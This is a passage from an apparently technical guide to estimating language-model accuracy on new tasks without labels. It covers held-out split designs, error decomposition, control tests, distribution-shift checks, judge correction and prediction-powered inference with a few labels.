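The third step is the easiest to get wrong. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) predicts a new model's scores on many benchmarks after running it on a few well-chosen ones, and tests two ways of handling a new kind of benchmark. In the "blind" test, Smola chooses which benchmarks to run without using the new kind. In the "aware" test, Smola can also use earlier models' scores on the new kind. The aware test suits a company that already has such scores, but a company with an unlabelled target needs the blind test.

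### Which claim each split supports

| Design | What the developer sets aside | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Single questions or results | The evaluator works on more data from the same datasets and models |
| Leave out one dataset | All records from one dataset | It works on a new dataset that resembles some of the source |
| Leave out a domain | All datasets of one subject or kind | It works on a new kind of task |
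| Leave out a model family | All models from one line, such as Qwen | It works on a new family about as strong as the others |
| Source-by-target table | Every dataset but one, in turn | It works for particular pairs of source and target |

Random splits are the weakest test. For example, Ye and colleagues note that a model's score on a task with two solved examples in the prompt is easy to predict if the training data contain that model's scores on the same task with one and with three examples.

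Even when a whole dataset is left out, closely related datasets may remain in the source data. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses a model's marked answers on one benchmark to predict its success on another. The average AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.86, not much lower than within a single benchmark. All three benchmarks tested mathematics (MATH500 and the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro). The paper presents the result as transfer across domains, but it supports a claim about new mathematics questions and provides little evidence about law or medicine. To test a claim about a new domain, the developer has to remove all the related datasets at once.

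Predictions are often worse for models from an unfamiliar family, but how much worse varies a lot. Bowyer and colleagues found almost no difference, though they tested only five families. Smola used five benchmark scores to predict the rest in 11 collections of scores, and compared the share of variation explained on random splits with the share on held-out families. On MMLU's subjects, the share fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. On a collection of text-embedding models it fell from 0.77 to 0.62, and on HELM Lite, a small suite of language-model benchmarks, from 0.72 to 0.38. These comparisons are rough, because the family figures are plain averages over families while the others pool all the models. The MMLU figures probably also understate the drop, because Smola identified families by model name, so a retrained Llama with an uninformative name could stay in the training data while the other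 Llamas were held out.

A split by release date is closer than a random split to what a company will face, but it can make a predictor look better than it is. When Smola used 30 older models on HELM Lite to predict 61 later ones, the predictions explained 0.72 of the variation, about the same as for random splits of the same size. Part of that share comes from predicting how the new models differ from the old ones as a group. Measured against the new models' own average, the share was only 0.37, compared with 0.68 for random splits.

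A source-by-target table takes more work, since twelve datasets give 132 ordered pairs, but it can separate a poor source from a hard target, which an average over targets can't. Large errors across a whole row indicate a poor source, and large errors down a whole column indicate a target that is hard to estimate from any source. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) found that prediction was substantially harder across different kinds of question than within one kind, and that success depended on the particular pair. The pair also mattered in AEBench, where Hu and colleagues' error was about four times as large from CosmosQA to the summarisation dataset as in the other direction. An evaluator trained on eleven datasets together will usually have smaller errors than those in the table, so the table is useful for finding patterns, but the leave-one-out runs give the company a better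 estimate of its expected error.

When both the model and the dataset will be new, the developer should hold out both, as Ye and colleagues did with combinations of model families and tasks. If the developer will be able to run its new model on old labelled data, the held-out models' results on other tasks can stay in the source data.

### Offset, slope and scatter

Suppose five held-out datasets give the results below. The last two columns show the source-average baseline, which for each dataset is the mean true accuracy of the other four.

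| True accuracy | Estimate | Error | Average of the other four | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | −15 | 52.5% | −37.5 |
| 75% | 70% | −5 | 56.3% | −18.8 |
| 60% | 65% | +5 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 45% | 60% | +15 | 63.8% | +18.8 |
| 30% | 55% | +25 | 67.5% | +37.5 |

The estimates fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against the true accuracies, so the correlation is 1, but their average error is 13 points. They are 5 points too high on average and span only 20 points, while the true accuracies span 60. They are still more accurate than a constant guess of 60%, which would have an average error of 18 points.

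To separate the parts of the error, the developer fits a line to the estimates. If $a_k$ is the true accuracy on dataset $k$, $\bar a$ the average of the $a_k$, and $\hat a_k$ the estimate, the line is

$$\hat a_k=\bar a+o+b\,(a_k-\bar a)+r_k,$$

where $o$ is the offset, $b$ the slope and $r_k$ the scatter that the line leaves over. With a least-squares fit, the mean squared error splits exactly into three parts:

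$$\frac1K\sum_k(\hat a_k-a_k)^2=o^2+(1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

In the example, $o=5$, $b=1/3$, the scatter is zero, and the variance of the true accuracies is 450. The three parts of the squared error are 25, 200 and 0, so the slope accounts for 89% of it. Subtracting 5 points from every estimate would lower the average error only from 13 to 12.

An offset suggests that something affects all the held-out datasets alike. The model may be more overconfident on them than on the source, a new answer format may have shifted every score, or a judge may accept too many wrong answers. A slope below 1 usually means that the estimates are too close to the source average, as Entropy Sentinel's may have been. The cause could be weak features, a source with too narrow a range of difficulty, or a regressor that can't extrapolate. A slope above 1 means that the estimates vary more than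 actual performance does, as ATC's can when confidences are close together.

Scatter means something differs from dataset to dataset. Estimates of 95%, 65%, 70%, 35% and 35% for the same five datasets have no offset and a slope of exactly 1, but are off by 8 points on average. No adjustment that treats all datasets alike can remove these errors. The developer has to look at the individual datasets for a cause, such as a shortcut that works on some of them or an unwritten convention like Company B's treatment of refunds. Some scatter is just chance. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, so scatter of that size needs no other explanation.

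The developer could use the fitted line to correct the estimates, but the correction may work less well on new datasets. In the example, tripling each estimate's distance from 65% and then subtracting 5 points would make all five exact, because the developer derived the correction from these same five datasets. On a new dataset, the correction would also triple any scatter, so a 4-point deviation would become 12 points. A fair test would derive the correction from four datasets and apply it to the fifth. If the developer has been studying the errors for ideas, a fair test would instead apply it to datasets the developer has not yet used.

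### Controls that expose false success

As with OPT-6.7B on MMLU, comparing an evaluator's error with the source average's error shows whether a small error is meaningful. The baseline, like the evaluator, can't use the held-out dataset's own accuracy. The constant guess of 60% in the example does use it. A developer would have had the average of the other four datasets instead, which is off by 22.5 points.

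This baseline also has a slope of −1/4, for the same reason that the chatbot categories needed centring. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show how much this can distort a test in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They trained classifiers on random numbers with random labels, leaving out one case at a time. A fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5, but regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23, because it had no signal to learn from and predicted values close to the training average. Random forests averaged 0.48. A negative correlation in a leave-one-out test may therefore mean only that the evaluator learned nothing. For yes-or-no labels, Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also removing one training case with the opposite label, which keeps the training average constant.

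Shuffling the features gives the right baseline whatever the bias. The developer gives each dataset another dataset's features, leaves the accuracies in place, retrains the evaluator, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real evaluator does no better than most of the shuffled ones, its success could be a coincidence. With five datasets, a random ordering is perfect once in 120 tries on average. All the records from one dataset should receive features from the same other dataset. Then, if some of a dataset's prompts are in the training data and others are in the test data, the evaluator can memorise which accuracy goes with the swapped features and do well even though they are meaningless, which reveals the leak.

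Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used a test of this kind to check whether their chatbot estimates picked out the four categories that the judge scored lowest. They compared the result with all 330 ways of choosing four categories from eleven. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates separated the bottom four perfectly, which would happen by chance once in 330 tries. For three other models the AUROC was 0.82. Chance would do at least as well 5.5% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

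Answer length needs its own control because it can be a strong predictor of failure. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat elaborate detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. That study also found that length doesn't explain the performance of every estimator, so the developer has to check by training a second evaluator with the same design and data but only length as input. If it does as well as the full evaluator, the other features add nothing. For Llama 3.1 8B's chatbot answers, length alone had a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's scores, compared with 0.89 for the full set of features, so much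 of that result could come from length. An evaluator can reasonably use length, but a new instruction to be brief could change how length relates to answer quality.

A developer can test judges and other evaluators that read text by removing the question. An evaluator that does just as well without it probably isn't checking whether the answer fits the question. It may have learned shortcuts from the answers alone, as probes do, such as that queries joining four tables are usually wrong or that a certain style belongs to a weak model. The test isn't conclusive, because some answers restate the question and some errors, such as a misspelt command in a query, are visible without it. The developer can also pair each answer with a different question. Most correct answers then become wrong, and an evaluator that checks them against the question should reject them.

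The last control is for the developer to choose the method inside each round of the rehearsal, using only datasets that are still in the source. Choosing it by its error on the target makes the reported error too low. Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each one's error on any target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, independently of the others. Every method then has an average error of 10 points, but reporting the best method for each target, as AEBench's table does, gives an average of 1.8. Ye and colleagues applied this control to their six model families, holding out one for making choices and another for the final test. This gives 30 combinations, but to save time they used only one of them in their search for a good set of tasks.

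Smola found that the standard settings explained only 5% of the variation on one sparse table of scores. Estimating the correlations another way would have raised this to 29%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and Smola kept the standard settings rather than choose after seeing the results.

### Ranking fifteen domains

Rammouz and colleagues tested whether an evaluator with labels from only one domain can rank domains correctly. One task was to detect offensive language in more than 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities. The other was to classify 3,000 Amazon reviews from each of 15 product categories as positive, neutral or negative. The classifiers for both tasks were RoBERTa, a simple linear model, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

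A second model, the error predictor, then took each tweet and the classifier's verdict on it and predicted whether the verdict was wrong. RoBERTa and a linear model were trained on verdicts marked right or wrong, while four larger language models had such examples in their prompts. The estimated accuracy was the share of verdicts that the error predictor did not flag as wrong. Each of the 15 domains served as the source in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over the sources, and how often each error predictor was right about individual tweets.

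| Method | Rank correlation, cities | Rank correlation, products | Right about single tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 | not reported |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.31 | −0.14 | 64% |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 | 83% |
| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini's average confidence | 0.25 | 0.16 | |
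| Baseline: similarity of label texts | 0.04 | 0.30 | |

With 15 domains, a single rank correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only three methods averaged above that, and only on the cities.

The study's first main finding is that rankings are more reliable when the true differences are larger. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 across product categories. Rammouz and colleagues also widened the gaps artificially by starting with perfect verdicts in one domain and adding more and more errors in the others. The correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 in conditions like those of the cities.

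The second finding is that the error predictor has to flag the kinds of cases that the classifier gets wrong. When the researchers added errors only to cases the predictor had flagged, the rankings were more stable than when they added errors at random. Because the researchers made the errors match the flags, the experiment shows that a match helps, but not how often real evaluators achieve one.

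The size of the gaps can't be the whole explanation, because the linear model and the text-similarity baseline both ranked the product categories more accurately than the cities, even though the gaps between products were smaller. The source of the labels also mattered. Llama's correlation on products was 0.59 when the labels came from gift cards and 0.01 when they came from software.

The linear model predicted errors on single tweets more accurately than any other predictor with a reported figure, but it ranked the cities worst of the six. These results don't support Rammouz and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate error predictors support more trustworthy rankings. The classifiers were right on about 81% of tweets, so a predictor that never flagged an error would also be right about 81% of the time, and it would give every city the same accuracy estimate of 100%. The linear model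 was right 83% of the time, which is hardly better. For ranking domains, rank correlation on held-out domains is a better basis for choosing an evaluator than single-answer accuracy, because an evaluator that rarely flags errors can still have high single-answer accuracy.

### The worst dataset and the number of datasets

In the five-dataset example, the average error of 13 points hides a 25-point overestimate on the dataset where the model is weakest. An overestimate is most dangerous there, because a company that saw an estimate of 55% might deploy a model that is right only 30% of the time. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found a similar problem in automatic scorers that check whether a source supports a statement. Scorers that were strong on some of its four datasets fell to chance level on others, and averaging over all four would partly hide this. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted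 as a judge, had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.92 on the same datasets, though some items went unscored. Developers should therefore report the signed error for every held-out dataset and name the worst one.

With few datasets, even the worst observed error is not an upper limit on future errors. If a method has no failures on five targets, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave 14% for no failures on 20.

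More questions per dataset would do little to reduce this uncertainty. They would make the five measured errors more precise, but wouldn't show how the evaluator behaves on a sixth dataset. The errors on the five datasets range from −15 to +25 points, and an interval based on those five numbers covers about the same range, so the estimate for the next dataset could easily be too low. If each dataset had 1,000 questions, treating all 5,000 as independent would give the 5-point offset a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.2 points, which overstates the evidence that the evaluator is too optimistic because it ignores the variation between datasets.

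To avoid an interval that is too narrow, the developer can resample whole datasets, with all their questions and prompts, and recalculate the result each time. When comparing two evaluators, it is better to first take the difference in their errors on each dataset, because both tend to do badly on the hard ones. If the claim is about new kinds of task, closely related datasets, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, should not each count as a separate piece of evidence. Repeated random splits don't add independent evidence either, because they reuse the same models and datasets. Smola widens the intervals for 50 repeated splits to allow for this, and gives no intervals for held-out model families because they are few and too unlike one another. On the embedding benchmarks, the share of variation explained was 0.87 for one held-out family and 0.32 for another, so their average would be a poor prediction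 for a new family.

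## Checking an estimate on the target itself

Tests on held-out datasets show how an evaluator did on past targets, but the next target may be unlike any of them. Once the text-to-SQL company has its own 1,000 unmarked questions, it can check whether they differ from the source and decide whether to rely on the estimate. If it can mark a few answers, it can also correct the estimate.

### Checks that need no target labels

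The most general check is to train a classifier to distinguish source questions from target questions. The company mixes 1,000 source questions with 1,000 of its own, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and tests it on the other half. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. An AUROC near 1 means the two sets hardly overlap, so the evaluator would have to extrapolate. If the AUROC is in between, the company can use the classifier's output to reweight the source questions. If a source question has a 0.8 probability of coming from the target, questions like it are four times as common in the target, so it should count four times. Reweighting corrects for covariate shift but not for other kinds of shift.

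The result depends on the classifier's input. A classifier given the full text would probably separate the two sets perfectly by the company's product names, even if the sets were equally hard. Using only the evaluator's own features would exclude such harmless differences, but the classifier would also fail to detect any change those features don't capture.

Embedding distance and the perplexity of the target's questions each reduce the comparison to one number, but neither measures difficulty directly. For example, Deng and Zheng's plain-background photographs were far from the training images but easy to classify.

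Another check is to compare evaluators that use different signals. Suppose a probe estimates accuracy at 75% and an assessor estimates it at 55%. At least one must be off by 10 points or more. Some disagreement is normal, so the company should compare this 20-point gap with the gaps on its held-out datasets. Close agreement is weaker evidence than a large gap, because both evaluators may make the same mistake. Judges that compare answers have a similar problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate the quality of answers from a judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation. Among the 15 judges it tested, cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers and frontier ones did not, so a user has to test each judge.

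A company with several models can also check how well the models' agreement rates fit a straight line. On the six image shifts where accuracy followed a line, Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line explained at least 97% of the variation. It explained only 23% on the tissue images and 42% on the wildlife photographs, where the accuracy line also fitted less well. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of small photographs, the agreement line explained 99.6% of the variation, but for a model with 90% source accuracy it gives an estimate of 80%, while the accuracy line gives 76%.

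These checks use only the features, so they cannot detect a change in correctness that leaves the features the same. They would give identical results for Company A and Company B, whose only difference is an unwritten rule about refunds. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) sets out the assumptions under which a change in features gives information about outcomes. Under label shift, a change in the overall mix of features can only come from a change in accuracy. If only the relation between features and correctness changes, detecting the change requires marked answers.

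### Shift in real users' prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested how well such measures track performance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They then tested each model on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places, in 192 combinations. GPT-4o judged whether each model's response was better than that of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target population.

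The table shows four measures of shift. MAUVE compares the distributions of two sets of embeddings, and values near 1 mean the distributions are similar. The Δ-score is 0.5 when target prompts are as typical of the source as the source's own prompts, and lower when they are less typical. BLEU measures shared word sequences. Higher perplexity means more shift.

| Target prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity | Losses to the opponent | Wins |
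|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | not tested | not tested |

As the gap between training and test months grew, the shift measured by MAUVE and the loss rate both tended to increase. Across the three kinds of shift, however, the measures predicted losses poorly. MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU all indicated the least shift for other user groups, where the models lost 87% of comparisons. Perplexity was lower there than for random samples. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE of 0.54 and lost 77% of comparisons. For later months, the average MAUVE was also 0.54, but the loss rate was 44%. A company therefore can't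 convert a MAUVE score into an expected loss of performance.

Part of the difference comes from the design of the tests. In the tests on later months, the opponent was also trained on the earlier months, so the two models' training was more similar than in the other tests. The loss rate measures how much better a model trained on the target population would be, not how often the original model's responses were acceptable.

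### When to withhold an estimate

An evaluator produces an estimate for any target, so the company needs a rule for when to withhold one. It has reason to do so when much of the target lies outside the range of the source, or when the evaluators disagree far more than they did on held-out datasets. The rule should also depend on the decision the company has to make. If it would deploy any model that is at least 60% accurate, an estimate of 85% that might be off by 12 points is good enough, but an estimate of 65% with the same uncertainty isn't.

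The company can test its rule on the held-out datasets. Suppose the rule withholds four of twelve estimates. If the average error is 11 points on those four and 4 points on the other eight, the rule is identifying bad estimates. If the two averages are similar, the rule only leaves the company with fewer estimates that are no more accurate on average.

Held-out datasets can also show how far off an estimate might be. Suppose the company tests a finished evaluator on 19 labelled datasets that it didn't use for training, and the largest error is 12 points. If the target and the 19 datasets are independent draws from the same population, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error. The target's error therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 12 points, so an interval of 12 points on either side of the estimate contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. This is a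 simple form of *conformal prediction*. It works with any evaluator, but an inaccurate one produces a wide interval.

The guarantee holds only if the target is drawn in the same way as the 19 datasets. If the company's database is messier than any in those datasets, the target is more likely than the others to have the largest error, and coverage could be far below 95%. Widening the interval doesn't restore the guarantee, because the source doesn't show how much wider it should be. Even without any shift, the 95% is an average over targets. If the label-free checks flag 10% of targets, and these include the 5% where the interval fails, the interval is wrong for half of the flagged targets.

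An estimate from a judge needs an additional check on how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. $J$ measures this as the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. A user can correct the judge's score by subtracting the share of incorrect answers it accepts, then dividing by $J$. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ before trusting the corrected score. In the biology test, Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.094 for Gemma 3's answers, so a 1-point error in its score would become an error of almost 11 points in the estimated accuracy. The 95% interval for $J$ ran from −0.06 to 0.25. Because this interval includes zero, the judge may have been no better than chance at recognising Gemma's correct answers, and the company should withhold an estimate based on its scores.

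Using acceptance rates measured on another model can increase bias. The same judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. In Fiedler's simulations, when $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both models' scores with the same rates made the comparison more biased than leaving the scores uncorrected.

### Correcting an estimate with a few labels

Grading a few of the model's answers on the target task can reveal problems that the label-free checks miss. Those grades are labels, so a company that uses them is no longer working in the strict no-label setting. It is auditing the label-free estimate and can't credit the result to the evaluator alone.

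Let $f_i$ be the predicted probability that answer $i$ is right, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on all $N$ target questions is

$$a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i).$$

The company already knows the first term, the average prediction. The second is the average amount by which the predictions are too low, which the company can estimate by marking a random sample $L$ of $n$ answers:

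$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}(y_i-f_i).$$

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that it is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in surveys. The AIPW method that Bowyer and colleagues tested has the same form but uses a regression on older models' results in place of the evaluator.

Suppose the 1,000 predictions average 72%. The company marks 50 random answers and finds 33 right, or 66%, while the predictions for those 50 average 74%. The predictions are 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is $72-8=64\%$. This is lower than the 66% from the labels alone because, judging by the predictions, the sample was 2 points easier than the whole target.

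The standard error depends on $s_d$, the standard deviation of the differences $y_i-f_i$ in the sample:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac nN\right)\frac{s_d^2}{n}}.$$

If $s_d$ is 0.40, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval from 53% to 75%. Labels alone would give a standard error of 6.6 points and an interval from 53% to 79%. The company would need about 70 labels instead of 50 to match the corrected estimate's precision with labels alone. If it wants to estimate accuracy on all future questions of the same kind, the 1,000 questions are a sample too, so it adds $s_y^2/N$ under the square root, where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the $y_i$. This raises the corrected estimate's standard error to 5.7 points.

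The 8-point gap has the same 5.5-point standard error, so it could be due to chance. The company would need to mark about 165 of the 1,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. But 50 labels would easily be enough to detect the 30-point overestimate at Company B.

The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, for any evaluator whose predictions the company fixed before marking the sample. But the marked answers must be a random sample of the target. Marking only the queries that employees complained about would make the model look worse than it is. The usual formula also fails if the company chooses each new question based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying this method to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't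 depend on earlier outcomes.

### When the evaluator adds nothing

At Company B, every prediction is 0.8, so the average prediction is the same for the sample and the whole target. The corrected estimate is therefore the share of marked answers that are right. The correction removes the 30-point bias, but all the information comes from the labels.

An evaluator whose predictions vary for no good reason does harm. If $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and correctness, and $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, then

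$$s_d^2=s_y^2+s_f^2-2\rho s_ys_f.$$

The correction improves on labels alone only if $s_d$ is smaller than $s_y$, which requires $\rho>s_f/(2s_y)$. In the example, $s_y$ is 0.48. If $s_f$ is 0.25, the correlation must be above 0.26, and an $s_d$ of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of 0.55. With no correlation, the standard error would be 7.4 points, compared with 6.6 from labels alone.

The usual remedy is to give the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

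$$\hat a_\lambda=\bar y_L+\lambda(\bar f_T-\bar f_L),$$

where $\bar y_L$ is the accuracy on the marked sample and the other two terms are the average predictions on the whole target and on the sample. A weight of 0 gives labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. For a large target, the best weight is the covariance of predictions and correctness divided by the variance of the predictions.

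In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a paper on machine translation, Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the best weight saves a fraction of about $\rho^2$ of the human labels, so a correlation of 0.55 saves about 30%. A negative correlation also helps, because the weight can be negative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the sample size, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions are uninformative.

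A judge can often agree with the true labels and still barely reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is 90% accurate, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which would save about 3% of the labels.

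*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can help. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. An unbiased correction that uses only the verdicts and labels then improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of labels would, however many unlabelled answers the judge marks. In the paper's experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

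The company also has to estimate the weight, usually from the same few labels. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then improves on labels alone only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. Right-or-wrong marks don't follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only a guide. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also adds a small bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. One solution is to split the labels in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

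### Recent results on language models

A company may want to know the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty, but dividing the labels by level leaves few for each. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for this case, called LACE. It uses six signals, including a judge's scores, comparisons with other models and the evaluated model's stated confidence. At each level, LACE compares the signals' values on the labeled answers with their values on all the answers. It then adjusts the accuracy estimate for the difference, using weights fitted to questions of similar difficulty.

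They tested Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B on 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They broke accuracy down by difficulty, school grade or length, depending on the benchmark. The table shows the mean squared error of labels alone divided by that of each method, so a value below 1 means the method was less accurate than labels alone.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
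|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 5.40 | 5.76 | 5.43 |
| Predictions fitted to the labels, without a correction | 3.21 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| LACE with the same weights at every level | 1.44 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| One combined prediction, with a fitted weight | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Separate corrections within five groups | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Raw judge score, with a fixed weight of 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

LACE was the best method in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of labels. Its overall ratio of 5.5 means typical errors were less than half as large as with labels alone. These gains are for accuracy at each level, so they don't show that LACE would save as many labels when estimating accuracy on a whole dataset. Several standard corrections did worse than labels alone, and the raw judge score did worst, as one would expect if that score varied a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness.

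To estimate accuracy on a whole dataset, a company may get most of the benefit of automatic scores by using them to choose which answers to mark. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping answers by their scores and marking a random sample from each group. The text-to-SQL company could sort its 1,000 queries by predicted probability, divide them into ten groups of 100, and mark five at random from each. The estimate is then the share of the 50 that are right. The sample has about the same mix of scores as the target, so a later correction has little left to fix. On three collections of human preferences and a test of whether answers matched their cited sources, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

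Marking more answers in the groups where correctness varies most sometimes helped further. But the company would first need a pilot sample to find those groups, and reusing the pilot labels can understate the uncertainty. On the citation test, 95% intervals computed from the pilot and later labels together contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

A company that marks a few answers every week may want to stop as soon as it has enough evidence that a new model beats its current one. Checking an ordinary test after every batch raises the chance of a false result. Tenzer and colleagues avoid this with a running score that starts at 1. After each batch, they multiply the score by a number that averages at most 1 if the new model is no better. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the company checks. Their version also uses predictions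 for unlabelled answers. Its guarantee for accuracy assumes label shift, so a change in the company's unwritten rules could still lead to a false result.
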